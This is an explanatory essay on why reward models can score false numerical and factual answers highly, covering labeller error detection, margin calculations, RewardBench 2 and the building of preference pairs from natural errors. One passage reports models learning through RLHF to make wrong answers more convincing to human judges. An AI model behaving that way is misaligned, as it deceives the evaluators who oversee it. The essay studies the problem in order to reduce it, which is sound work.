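Many correct answers don't match the true value exactly, so a checker needs a rule for how much difference to allow. The usual rule is a fixed margin, and its size can change a score a great deal. When Hiray and colleagues raised the margin from 0.2% to 5%, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 76.7%. In Li and Liu's calculation test, the version trained on arithmetic got 6% of results exactly right but 32% within 1%.

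A fixed margin can reject ordinary rounding and accept a wrong figure. If the true value is 5.7%, "about 6%" is off by 5.3% of that value and fails even the generous 5% margin, while "5.8%" passes. Most readers would judge these answers the other way round. Fixed margins are even worse for years. The years 1998 and 2001 differ by only 0.15%, so a 0.2% margin would accept either as the year Google was founded.

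A better test starts with the precision that the answer asserts. Let *x* be the stated figure, *t* the true value and *u* the size of one step in the last digit given. The figure is acceptable if

$$|x - t| \le \frac{u}{2}.$$

If the true value is 5.7%, "6%" is correct because *u* is 1 percentage point, so the answer covers 5.5% to 6.5%. "6.0%" is wrong because *u* is 0.1 percentage points, so the answer covers only 5.95% to 6.05%. "5.8%" is also wrong because it covers only 5.75% to 5.85%. Words such as "about" and "roughly" can justify a somewhat wider range, but a year has to match exactly.

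Round numbers are ambiguous, because "300" may be exact or correct only to the nearest hundred. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise citations that misreport their source. In one case, a model worked out that the correct figure was 278 but accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation, a tendency the paper calls approximation bias. Describing 278 participants as "about 300" would be acceptable, but readers of a scientific paper would take "300" as an exact count.

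The test should also depend on how the figure will be used. If someone asks how high inflation was, "about 6%" is a good answer for 5.7%. If they ask what a $300,000 interest-only loan will cost them, the same rounding matters because it raises the yearly interest from $17,100 to $18,000. If a contract sets a limit of 5.8%, rounding 5.7% to 6% makes a rate within the limit appear to exceed it. A reasonable rule is to accept a rounded figure only if it passes the precision test and the rounding wouldn't change the decision or comparison the user is trying to make.

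False precision is the opposite fault. If export totals of $50 billion and $44 billion are correct to the nearest billion, the true fall could be anywhere from about 10% to 14%. "About 12%" is a fair summary, but the data don't support the decimals in "12.04%". Removing the extra digits fixes the error, so it is milder than stating a wrong value, unless those digits affect a decision.

A tolerance rule works only if the program can read the figure. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, a strict program accepted 0.5% of Mistral Small 4's answers in scientific notation. After a fixed rule rewrote the answers in a standard form, the program accepted 99.6%. Nearly all the apparent errors came from the scoring, and a reward model trained on the strict labels would have learned to reject correct answers.

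### Why wrong figures are hard to score

If two answers are identical except that one says exports fell by 12% and the other says 21%, a reward model can't use tone or fluency to choose between them. It needs the correct figure or a way to work it out.

Small errors are harder to notice than large ones. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, tested this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four sets of maths word problems. They took solutions that each model had got right, added either 1 or 101 to a number in an essential step, and deleted everything after it. The model then continued from the altered text, and the researchers counted how often it still reached the correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the results were:

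| Model | Correct after adding 1 | Correct after adding 101 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 79% |

Recovery also depended on the kind of error. On GSM8K, GPT-4, the only model in this part of the study, recovered from 95% of copying errors, where the correct number still appeared earlier in the text. It recovered from 79% of calculation errors, but from only 26% when the wrong result appeared twice. A wrong figure that an answer uses consistently may therefore be harder to catch than one that contradicts the rest.

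These were old models continuing a text, which is a different task from judging a finished answer. The errors were also artificial. When Yee and colleagues examined 74 solutions that GPT-4 had got wrong by itself, only 7 contained a calculation error that carried through the solution. The effect of size still fits the case of Poland's GDP, where the user became suspicious because the figures looked too high. Many wrong figures are less obvious. Iwamoto and colleagues examined 375 false numerical answers from HaluEval, a collection in which a model had produced errors on purpose, and most had the same number of digits as the correct figure.

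Few studies directly test how reward models respond to altered figures, but there is more evidence on language models acting as judges. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to insert errors into its own answers, had people vet the changes, and asked judges to score both versions. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and had a grading guide, it failed to lower the score for 68% of factual answers with altered numbers, such as 1887 in place of 1987. It failed in only 16% to 22% of cases when the errors were miscopied numbers, wrong units or wrong formulas in reasoning problems. This is probably because a reasoning problem contains the information the judge needs to find the mistake, whereas nothing in a factual answer shows that 1887 is wrong.

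The judge graded on a scale of 1 to 3, which leaves little room to deduct for one wrong digit in a long answer, but a five-point scale helped only slightly. A reference answer helped much more: with one, GPT-4 Turbo missed 11% of all factual alterations and 4% of those in reasoning problems. The comparison somewhat favours using a reference answer, because the researchers then counted a miss only if the altered answer received full marks. Judges have also become much better since 2024.

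The tests of reward models themselves come from mathematics. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) changed the numbers in the question and left the solution alone. This shifted the scores more than truncating or shuffling the question did, especially on GSM8K. Reward models can evidently react when the figures in a question and an answer don't match, but this doesn't help them check a figure that the question doesn't contain. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) altered figures in the solutions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell by 0.85 for one model that scores mathematical steps and by 0.45 for another.

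None of these experiments covers a pair like the exports answers, in which an ordinary factual statement has the wrong percentage and there is no calculation to check. Developers can test this by changing one figure in each correct answer and recording the reward margin separately for each type and size of error. A reward model that penalises 90% but not 21% has probably learned which figures look plausible rather than which are correct.

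## Why reward models give high scores to false answers

A reward model can give a false answer a high score because the people who labelled its training data didn't notice the error. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Labellers compare answers quickly.
2. They can't see many errors without looking up the facts.
3. They can see at a glance how confident, detailed and long an answer is.
4. They therefore often choose the more confident, detailed or longer answer, even when it is wrong.
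5. A reward model trained on their choices learns to give those traits high scores.

A reward model can give high scores to false answers even when it works as its developers intended, because it predicts labellers' choices and labellers sometimes prefer false answers. The damage depends mainly on how many errors labellers miss.

### How many errors people notice

Recent evidence comes from a simpler task than comparing two answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and asked them to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong and why.

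| Error in the suggested figure | How often participants caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or type of emissions | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules of the task | 31% |

Participants missed more than two-thirds of the errors that required them to apply a rule, even though the rules (for example, that a figure had to cover the whole company) were printed under every table. Someone comparing two chatbot answers about a country's exports usually has no table to check, and would probably do worse.

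Haste seems to be only part of the explanation. Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, whether they got it right or wrong, and total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. Once the researchers accounted for age, sex and other differences, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10%, on top of a payment of £1.95, made no clear difference. It may have been too small, or people may already have been trying their best. The argument applies equally to careless labellers and to careful ones who can't see the error.

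Participants rejected slightly fewer figures when they had to type in the correct figure after rejecting a wrong one. A developer who asks labellers to document every error might therefore get fewer reports of errors. People who were sceptical of AI also caught more errors than people who liked it.

Labellers also disagree about correctness much more than you might expect for a factual question. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed HelpSteer2-Disagreements, a collection in which several people had rated the same answers from 0 to 4. Correctness ratings were at least two points apart for 42% of answers, and helpfulness ratings for 43%. The collection's name suggests it may contain more contested answers than ordinary data. Still, if everyone had checked the facts, correctness ratings should have been closer together than helpfulness ratings.

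One reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and the range tends to split into separate clusters when labellers disagree. Developers could use this to find answers that need a second look. It won't help with an error that every labeller missed, because their ratings will agree.

### Confidence, detail and length

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, the classic study of confidence, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked paid online workers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models. Other workers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated that refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, and that factual errors lowered it much less.

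Part of this difference may come from noise. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.94 for refusals). The estimate relied on the crowdworkers' own error marks, so unreliable marks would make factual errors look less important than they were.

The crowdworkers' general impressions of an answer also affected their judgements of fact. The researchers mixed in some answers that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these answers, even though being irrelevant didn't make them less true.

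In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared the results with the crowdworkers' marks. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, probably because they were shorter, but the crowdworkers reported more errors in them. If the crowdworkers had been labelling preference pairs, they would have penalised the more accurate answers.

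Assertiveness also correlated with the overall score (0.68). This doesn't prove that a confident tone earns a higher score, since better answers may also sound more confident. The researchers also acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased. The experiment that deliberately changed the tone is stronger evidence.

Language models that label data can also favour long, detailed answers over accurate ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found an example in a widely used test set scored by GPT-4. One answer to a question about business etiquette in Japan listed 13 points, including the claim that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings, which is close to the opposite of the truth. The other answer was short and accurate. GPT-4 gave the long answer 7 or 8 out of 10 and the short one 5 or 6.

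Preferring detail is often reasonable, though. RM-Bench, another test suite, pairs short correct answers with longer answers that contain an inserted error, to find reward models that give too much weight to style. In the hardest set of general questions, Land and Bikel's method flagged 32% of the labels as probably wrong. One user had asked for a recipe for tahu gejrot, an Indonesian tofu dish. The answer labelled better described the dish in one sentence, while the one labelled worse listed the ingredients and steps. Most people who wanted to cook it would rightly choose the second answer. Developers therefore shouldn't remove all reward for detail, but they should penalise a false detail more than they reward a true one.

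### What missed errors do to the reward margin

The effect of missed errors on a reward model can be calculated. Suppose labellers compare many pairs in which one answer is correct and the other contains a factual error. When they notice the error, they choose the correct answer 90% of the time. When they don't, they choose it only 40% of the time, because the false answer tends to sound more confident or give more detail. If they notice a share *q* of the errors, the share of labels that favour the correct answer is

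$$p = 0.9q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.5q.$$

Suppose also that the reward model can't tell these pairs apart, so it gives all of them the same margin *m*. A share *p* of the labels puts the correct answer first and the rest put the false answer first, which makes the average Bradley–Terry loss

$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m).$$

The slope of this loss is σ(*m*) − *p*. Training stops moving the margin when the slope is zero, which happens when σ(*m*) = *p*, or

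$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Errors noticed | Labels favouring the correct answer | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 1.73 |
| 30% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 45% | −0.20 |

If labellers notice only 10% of the errors, the reward model learns to give the false answer the higher score. Best-of-*n* selection between the two answers would then pick the false one. Reinforcement learning would magnify the difference. With β = 0.1, the ideal solution makes the false answer about seven times as likely, relative to the correct one, as it was before training.

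The detection rates that Beck and colleagues measured give a rough idea of the margin's size, although their participants judged single figures, not pairs. If labellers noticed 82% of errors, as participants did with wrong digits, the margin would be 1.45. If they noticed 31%, as with broken rules, it would be 0.22. The same labellers would therefore train a reward model to penalise wrong digits strongly but broken rules very weakly.

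Whether the margin is positive or negative depends on which answer labellers choose when they miss an error. If they chose at random, they would pick the correct answer 50% of the time, so missed errors would shrink the margin but could not push it below zero. The margin can turn negative only if labellers who miss the errors prefer the false answers on average. If they chose the correct answer only 30% of the time in those cases, they would have to notice a third of all errors to bring the margin up to zero.

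Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because it only brings the learned margin closer to −0.20. Voting makes things worse. If each labeller has a 45% chance of choosing the correct answer, a majority of five independent labellers will choose it only 41% of the time. Discussion works better than voting, because one person who finds an error can tell the others. If each of the five has a 10% chance of noticing it, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will. Suppose the group chooses the correct answer 90% of the time when someone has noticed the error, and 40% of the time when nobody has. It would choose correctly in about 60% of all cases, and the margin would be positive again.

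A reward model may well learn to distinguish absurd claims from plausible ones instead of treating all errors alike. It would then learn to score true answers well above false ones when the error is a kind labellers usually catch, and below them when it is a kind they usually miss. If 80% of the errors in a test were obvious and 20% were subtle, that reward model could reach 80% accuracy and still score the false answer higher in every subtle case.

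### What the reward model already knows

One objection to the argument is that a reward model learns from more than labels. Developers build it from a language model already trained on a great deal of text, so it may contain facts that the labellers didn't know. If the labels favour true answers in most pairs, training could teach it to give higher scores in general to answers it represents as true. It could then penalise errors that the labellers would have missed.

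There is some evidence that reward models give high scores to false answers partly because they lack the knowledge or reading ability to spot the errors. Malik and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on the same preference data. On the factuality part of RewardBench 2, their test suite, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 74.3% and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 81.3%. Because the labels were the same, the larger model's extra knowledge or better reading must account for most of the difference.

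Labels still matter a lot. The researchers compared training on 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o with training on 80,000 pairs selected from public collections. With the same starting model, the larger set produced factuality scores 9 to 13 points higher, but the smaller set was much better for teaching reward models to recognise off-topic answers. Part of the larger set's advantage may be artificial, because GPT-4o also helped label the factuality test. A reward model that had learned to imitate GPT-4o, including its mistakes, would do well on that test.

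In some runs in the same study, the researchers made the labels systematically wrong by reversing preferences in the training data. One of the resulting reward models averaged 6.1% on the test suite, far below the roughly 25% that guessing would achieve on most of it. After reinforcement learning with that reward model, the answering model's average score on nine benchmarks fell from 54.1 to 38.0. The knowledge in the starting model didn't protect it from bad labels. Real labels are far better than reversed ones, but they could push a reward model in the same direction on errors that labellers nearly always miss.

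### Experts, more time and search tools

Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained, well-motivated annotators would solve part of the problem. In the calculation above, such annotators would notice a larger share of the errors. They would have to notice about two-thirds of them to teach the reward model a margin of 1.

Experts can probably spot mistakes in their own field, but not every kind of mistake. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, scientists working without a checklist rarely noticed invented citation details. A reward model trained on their choices would therefore learn to penalise scientific errors much more than citation errors.

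More time helps labellers only if they can use it to find evidence. Someone who doesn't know when Google was founded won't learn the date by rereading the answer, but can find it in seconds with a search engine. Search should help people much as reference answers helped the language model judge in Doddapaneni and colleagues' tests, although people can also find outdated pages and false stories.

The main obstacle to checking every claim is the time it takes. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and each takes a minute to check. Checking both answers in 80,000 pairs would take over 53,000 hours, or about 27 years of full-time work for one person. This is one reason developers use language models as labellers. But a language model that labels from memory has the same problem as a person who does, and its mistakes are more consistent. Checking only the claims on which the two answers differ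 would take less time, and would be enough to decide which answer is more accurate.

### Effects on the answering model

Two studies from 2024 examined how training affects answers, each testing a different part of the argument. Both used models that are now old.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading comprehension and programming questions were correct. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but they learned to make wrong answers more convincing because doing so raised their score.

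The experiment is a reasonable model of ordinary labelling despite its time limit. People with an hour and a search engine might have caught many of these errors, but few labellers work under those conditions.

In the same year, Lin, Gao and colleagues traced false claims to the standard training process in *FLAME*. They found that the usual rewards favour longer and more detailed answers, and that models trained with these rewards wrote longer biographies with a lower share of correct claims. If 10% of claims are false, an answer with 10 claims contains one false claim on average and an answer with 30 contains three. The extra claims are also likely to cover more obscure details, which the model knows less well.

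In their standard setup, the reward came from the answering model itself, acting as a judge, so hurried human labellers can't be the only source of the preference for length. The judge may have learned this preference from human writing and ratings earlier in its training, or it may have lacked the knowledge to check the details.

Lin and colleagues also found a cause unrelated to wrong labels. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model, to write biographies and measured factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. In one run, they used DPO on pairs of biographies. A version of the model that could look up documents wrote the chosen biography, and the model wrote the rejected one from memory. The chosen biographies were more accurate, at 55.4% against 39.1%, but after training on these pairs, the model's factual precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, and the average number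 of false claims per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9.

This is probably because the chosen biographies contained facts the model hadn't learned. A few hundred biographies couldn't teach it thousands of new facts, but they could teach it to write as if it had already learned them. When the model wrote both biographies in each pair from memory, and the researchers chose the more accurate one, factual precision rose from 37.9% to 41.6%. The source of the answers therefore matters as well as the correctness of the labels, which is a reason to build pairs from mistakes the answering model has actually made.

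### How RewardBench 2 tests factual accuracy

The factuality part of RewardBench 2 directly measures whether reward models give false answers high scores. It has 475 questions from real conversations between people and chatbots. Each question comes with four answers, one of them labelled accurate. A reward model scores all four and gets the question right if the accurate answer has the highest score, so guessing would get about 25% of the questions right.

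Malik and colleagues collected the answers from nine language models. Some contain errors the models made while answering normally, and others contain subtle factual mistakes the researchers had told the models to make. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers grouped one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the answer it judged most accurate in each group. The researchers dropped the questions on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total, and spot-checked examples.

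One question is how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. In one false answer, Test cricket awards a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. In another, each team plays at least four innings, when the real maximum is two. Someone who follows cricket would notice both errors immediately, but anyone else could easily believe the second.

The labelling method limits what the test can measure. If GPT-4o and Claude both missed an error, the false answer could end up labelled as the accurate one. Dropping the questions on which they disagreed made the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removed many of the errors that are hardest for language models to detect. A reward model could therefore do well on this test and still miss those errors.

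LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B, a language model that Contextual AI trained to act as a judge, had the highest factuality score among the leading models in the paper, at 87.2%. It still gave a false answer the top score on about one question in eight. A second LMUnit model and Skywork's scorer tied at 84.6%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast general model, scored 67.4%.

Newer results are less specific. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published average scores for about 20 reward models across all six parts of RewardBench 2. Another Skywork model scored highest, at 78.2%, while their own two models scored just under 66%. These averages are a weak measure of how well a model judges facts. In the original results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the top five overall despite its lower score on facts. The strongest general models of late 2026 would probably be much better judges than any model in these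 comparisons.

### Natural errors are harder to detect

Malik and colleagues also built versions of the factuality test in which the false answers had only natural errors, only induced errors, or a mix of the two. Reward models did worst on the version with only natural errors. The researchers give no figures for the difference, but they conclude that reward models are good at detecting induced errors.

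A plausible reason for this is that a model making a natural error writes the text it predicts is most likely, so the error fits the rest of the answer. A model instructed to make a mistake has to choose less likely text, and may produce something odd, such as a cricket rule that awards a bonus for hitting the ball hard. A reward model can give the odd answer a lower score without knowing the rules of cricket.

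Shared knowledge between the reward model and the answering model probably adds to the problem. In a separate experiment with 977 prompts, reward models slightly favoured text from the language model they were built on, or from its close relatives. If both models learned the same false date from similar training text, the reward model has no basis for penalising it. Developers face a dilemma, because reinforcement learning in the same study worked best when the two models were related. An outside source of evidence would let them keep using related models without relying on what both learned in training.

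The final test mixes natural and induced errors because natural errors alone would have left too few questions. The paper counts 213 natural and 269 induced cases, which add up to seven more than the final total of 475. A developer should ask for separate scores on the two kinds, because a hypothetical reward model could score 85% overall by getting 95% of the induced cases right and only 72% of the natural ones.

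### Wrong labels in the test itself

In 2026, Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels in seven test sets, including RewardBench 2. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the "people" were 114 AI models released between 2023 and 2026. The probability that a model with ability θ agrees with a question's label is

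$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big).$$

The parameter *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The floor *c* is roughly the chance of agreeing with the label by luck, and the ceiling *d* is the chance that an extremely capable model agrees with it.

Stronger models usually agree with a question's label more often than weaker ones do, but less often when the label is wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, with the ceiling fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the label when the second version fitted the responses better. They flagged 874 labels across the seven test sets. According to GPT-5.4, which reviewed the arguments for and against each label, 81% of the flagged labels were wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the others.

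The method flagged 37 of the 380 RewardBench 2 factuality questions in the audit, or about 10%. If 81% of those are also wrong or debatable, that is about 30 questions, or 8%. A perfect reward model might then score as low as 92%, so the best reported score of 87.2% would be closer to the practical limit than it looks. The factuality questions also separated strong models from weak ones less sharply than any of the other 31 question groups in the audit.

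If the best models all make the same factual error, the method will make a correct label look wrong. The audit includes a case that illustrates this risk, in which a user asked for ten flashcards about genetics and related subjects. One answer followed the requested format but described two well-known research tools incorrectly. The other ignored the format but was more accurate, and RewardBench 2 labels it as the better answer. Every general language model in the panel disagreed with that label. Land and Bikel classify the case as subjective because the judges' instructions asked them to consider both format and accuracy. For a test of factual accuracy, though, the label is defensible, and the models all gave the higher score to the false answer.

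The audit also casts doubt on one of the leading results. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scorer matched 78% of the flagged labels in the preference tests, while other reward models matched 38%. Its training data may have included the test questions, since its developers used about 40 million pairs from public sources, or they may have tuned it too closely to the test. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because the training data isn't public. If the same rates apply to the factuality questions, matching bad labels would be worth about four points, more than the scorer's 1.9-point lead over Claude Opus 4.

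Land and Bikel suggest that ambiguous pairs may still be usable for training, even though they make poor test questions, because noise averages out over many examples. This is true of random mistakes. If labellers choose the correct answer 85% of the time and a computer fault then reverses 10% of all labels at random, 78% still favour the correct answer, and the margin shrinks from 1.73 to about 1.27. Mistakes that consistently favour the longer or more confident answer don't cancel out. Developers can check a random sample of pairs against evidence before training and count how many of the wrong labels favour the longer answer. If well over half do, adding more pairs from the same source will strengthen the bias.

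## Training a reward model on real model errors

Developers need many examples of factual errors to teach a reward model about them. They can collect mistakes that a model made while answering ordinary questions (natural errors), tell a model to make mistakes or set it up to make them (induced errors), or edit mistakes into correct answers (inserted errors). A reward model that sees thousands of examples can learn the habits of whoever wrote them, even though nobody can tell which method produced a single sentence such as "Exports fell by 21%".

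*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a meta-study of tests for hallucination detectors, sorts errors in nearly the same way but calls the groups natural, semi-natural and synthetic. One semi-natural test, PsiloQA, withholds the text that a model needs to answer a question, so the model has to guess. HaluEval's false answers, which a model wrote on request, count as induced errors here but as synthetic in *Mycelium*.

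Real errors can still be a skewed sample. HaluEval-Wild uses questions from real users, but only those likely to make a model fail, so some kinds of error are far more common in it than in everyday use.

### The case for natural errors

A reward model can learn to penalise any feature the rejected answers share, even one unrelated to truth. Errors made on purpose often share such a feature. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write code that used functions that didn't exist. With a simple prompt, the models started some of the function names with "Fake" or "Bogus". A model trained on those examples learns to avoid those words and can go on inventing functions with sensible names.

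Errors created on purpose also tend to differ in kind from those models make naturally. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (Zhang, Gangal and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors in GPT-4's replies with three sets of errors created on purpose. The sets came from HaluEval, from FADE, which swaps names and other details in text written by people, and from the paper's own method, in which GPT-4 rewrites a chatbot's replies to make them false.

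| Kind of error | GPT-4's natural errors | Zhang and colleagues' rewrites | HaluEval | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported detail about a real person or thing | 54% | 53% | 44% | 16% |
| New person or thing brought in | 5% | 16% | 37% | 68% |
| Fits none of the listed patterns | 31% | 5% | 2% | 4% |

A reward model trained on FADE would learn mostly from examples of wrong names, while GPT-4 mostly attached false details to the right names. Nearly a third of GPT-4's natural errors fitted none of the patterns, and all three methods produced few such errors.

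The last premise is that a reward model mostly has to score natural errors, because nobody tells the answering model to make mistakes during reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues also found that natural errors are harder to detect than induced ones. If these premises are right, a reward model trained on induced errors could do well on a test of induced errors but miss natural ones during reinforcement learning.

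The differences between synthetic and natural errors don't show that synthetic errors are useless for training. Belikova and Rykov warn that results on synthetic errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones, but they don't measure how much is lost. A careful developer can also remove giveaways from synthetic errors, such as the word "Fake". Natural errors also contain shortcuts that a reward model can learn. For example, if a model writes longer answers when it is uncertain of the facts, the reward model can learn to penalise length instead of factual errors.

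### The case for made errors

Inserting errors into text costs less than having people label natural ones. Zhang and colleagues paid about 0.8 cents for each rewritten reply and 20 cents to have a person check one. For *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) spent about $3,000 on 35,074 training passages with inserted errors, or about 9 cents each. Their human annotators took about ten minutes per answer and earned $3.50 for each. At that rate, annotating the same number of natural answers would have cost over $120,000.

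Errors inserted on purpose also come with labels. A developer who changes 12% to 21% knows which words are wrong and what the correct figure is. Natural errors have to be found first, and people disagree about what counts as one. Mishra and colleagues' trained annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error and 60% of the time on its exact type. Labels for inserted errors are less certain when a language model makes the changes. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 replies that GPT-4 was supposed to have made false and found that 5 were still faithful to the source.

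The best argument for synthetic errors is that some natural errors are too rare to collect. Suppose a model makes a factual error in 1 answer out of 100, and 3% of those errors are percentages calculated on the wrong base. A developer would have to check about 3.3 million answers to find 1,000 such errors, but could generate 1,000 in an afternoon with a short program. This argument gets stronger as models improve, because natural errors become rarer.

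### How well made errors prepare a model for natural ones

Most of the evidence comes from detectors, which classify whether an answer contains an error. This is similar to a reward model's task, except that a reward model must also weigh errors against the answer's other qualities.

Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, worked with a Google chatbot that had to present arguments from a database without leaving any out or adding its own. They created errors in its answers by editing only the input arguments. They deleted an argument that the answer mentioned to create an unsupported claim, or added one that it didn't cover to create an omission.

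A detector trained on 503 examples, each either correct or containing synthetic errors, scored 0.998 on synthetic hallucinations and 0.953 on natural ones when tested on 35 new topics. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random faulty answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would give 0.5. The score fell to 0.851 on a mixed group of subtler natural errors, such as changing "consensus" to "unanimity".

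Adding 70 examples with natural errors to the training data lowered the score for natural hallucinations from 0.953 to 0.920 but raised the score for omissions from 0.905 to 0.956. Natural errors are therefore not automatically better training data, at least in such small numbers. However, the setting favoured artificial errors, because the chatbot had written all the answers itself, leaving no traces of editing, and the detector could compare each answer with the supplied arguments. A reward model that has to judge an open question from memory may not transfer what it learned as easily.

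Zhang and colleagues compared different ways of making errors by training the same small model on each of the three sets and testing it on GPT-4's natural errors. They measured F1, which combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and averaged it over faithful and false replies. The detector scored 0.625 when trained on FADE, 0.702 on HaluEval and 0.762 on the rewritten replies, so it did better when the artificial errors resembled the natural ones.

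The correct examples mattered too. The researchers had asked GPT-4 to rewrite replies to make them faithful, and used the rewrites as correct examples. When they used the original replies instead, F1 fell from 0.762 to 0.683, below the result with HaluEval. Only 41 of 100 original replies they checked were fully faithful, so many of the supposedly correct examples contained errors.

Mishra and colleagues trained their detector, FAVA, entirely on inserted errors and tested it on natural errors in answers by ChatGPT and Llama 2. FAVA is a 7-billion-parameter model that retrieves Wikipedia passages before checking for errors. Its F1 score for detecting whether a ChatGPT sentence contained an error was 79.6 out of 100, compared with 64.8 for ChatGPT with retrieved documents and 60.8 for GPT-4 without them. A small model can evidently learn to find many natural errors by training on inserted ones.

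FAVA was much weaker on invented things, such as a book that doesn't exist, with an F1 of 16.7 on ChatGPT's answers and 52.2 on Llama 2 70B's. Mishra and colleagues explain that recognising an invention often takes a wide search, whereas FAVA uses only five documents. More training pairs wouldn't fix that. The study also excluded errors in numerical reasoning, so it gives no evidence that inserted percentage errors prepare a model for natural ones.

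OpenAI trained CriticGPT (2024), a model that criticises computer code, on subtle bugs that people had inserted into code written by ChatGPT. These people also described each bug as if they had just found it. OpenAI then tested the critic on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. It was useful on both, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. A reward model with the same fault would penalise correct answers, so its training data needs plenty of correct answers that look suspicious.

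Together, these results favour training on a mixture of natural and synthetic errors. Natural errors show which mistakes the answering model makes, and synthetic ones can add kinds of mistake that the natural examples lack, provided that they resemble natural errors and someone has checked the correct answers.

### Building the pairs

A developer can turn natural errors into preference pairs as follows:

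1. Put real users' questions to the current answering model and save several answers to each.
2. Check the claims and figures against evidence, and mark every error.
3. Correct each error with the smallest edit that makes the answer true.
4. Match the two answers in length, tone and format.
5. Add pairs that break any remaining pattern, including some in which the more confident answer is the correct one.
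6. Set aside whole topics and whole types of error for testing.
7. Train the reward model and test it on each type of error separately.
8. Train the answering model with it, collect new answers and start again.

Suppose someone asks which paper introduced the Bradley–Terry model. The answering model gives the correct authors, journal and year but invents the title "A Probability Model for Ranking Competitors". The real title is "Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs". The invented title fits the question better than the real one, so a reward model that scores answers by plausibility will rate the invented title higher.

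Another user asks by what percentage exports fell when they went from $50 billion to $44 billion. The model divides the drop by the new value instead of the original, so its answer is "about 14%" rather than 12%.

Saving several answers to the same question helps because a model that often gets it wrong may sometimes get it right. If the model gives a wrong figure 30% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten answers will contain a wrong figure. The developer can then pair a correct answer with a wrong one without editing either. If the model never gets the answer right, someone has to write the correction.

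Corrections need checking as carefully as the original answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make 100 replies faithful, the number of faithful replies rose only from 41 to 51. When Mishra and colleagues asked ChatGPT to correct its own biographies, the measured share of correct claims fell from 66.7% to 58.6%, and to 62.7% even with retrieved documents. Those models are old, but a correction may still add new errors or leave the old one in place.

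The smallest edit sometimes changes more than one word. If the answer later calls the 14% fall "about a seventh", the developer has to change that to "about an eighth" as well. Otherwise the chosen answer contradicts itself, and the reward model may learn to reward contradictions.

The finished pairs could look like this:

| Question | Chosen | Rejected | Shortcut that stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
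| Which paper introduced the Bradley–Terry model? | "Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs", Biometrika, 1952. | "A Probability Model for Ranking Competitors", Biometrika, 1952. | Prefer answers without a citation |
| Which paper introduced the Bradley–Terry model? | "Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs", Biometrika, 1952. | Possibly "A Probability Model for Ranking Competitors", but I'm not certain. | Prefer the cautious answer |
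| Exports fell from $50 billion to $44 billion. What was the percentage change? | They fell by about 12%. | They fell by about 14%. | Prefer the longer or more detailed answer |
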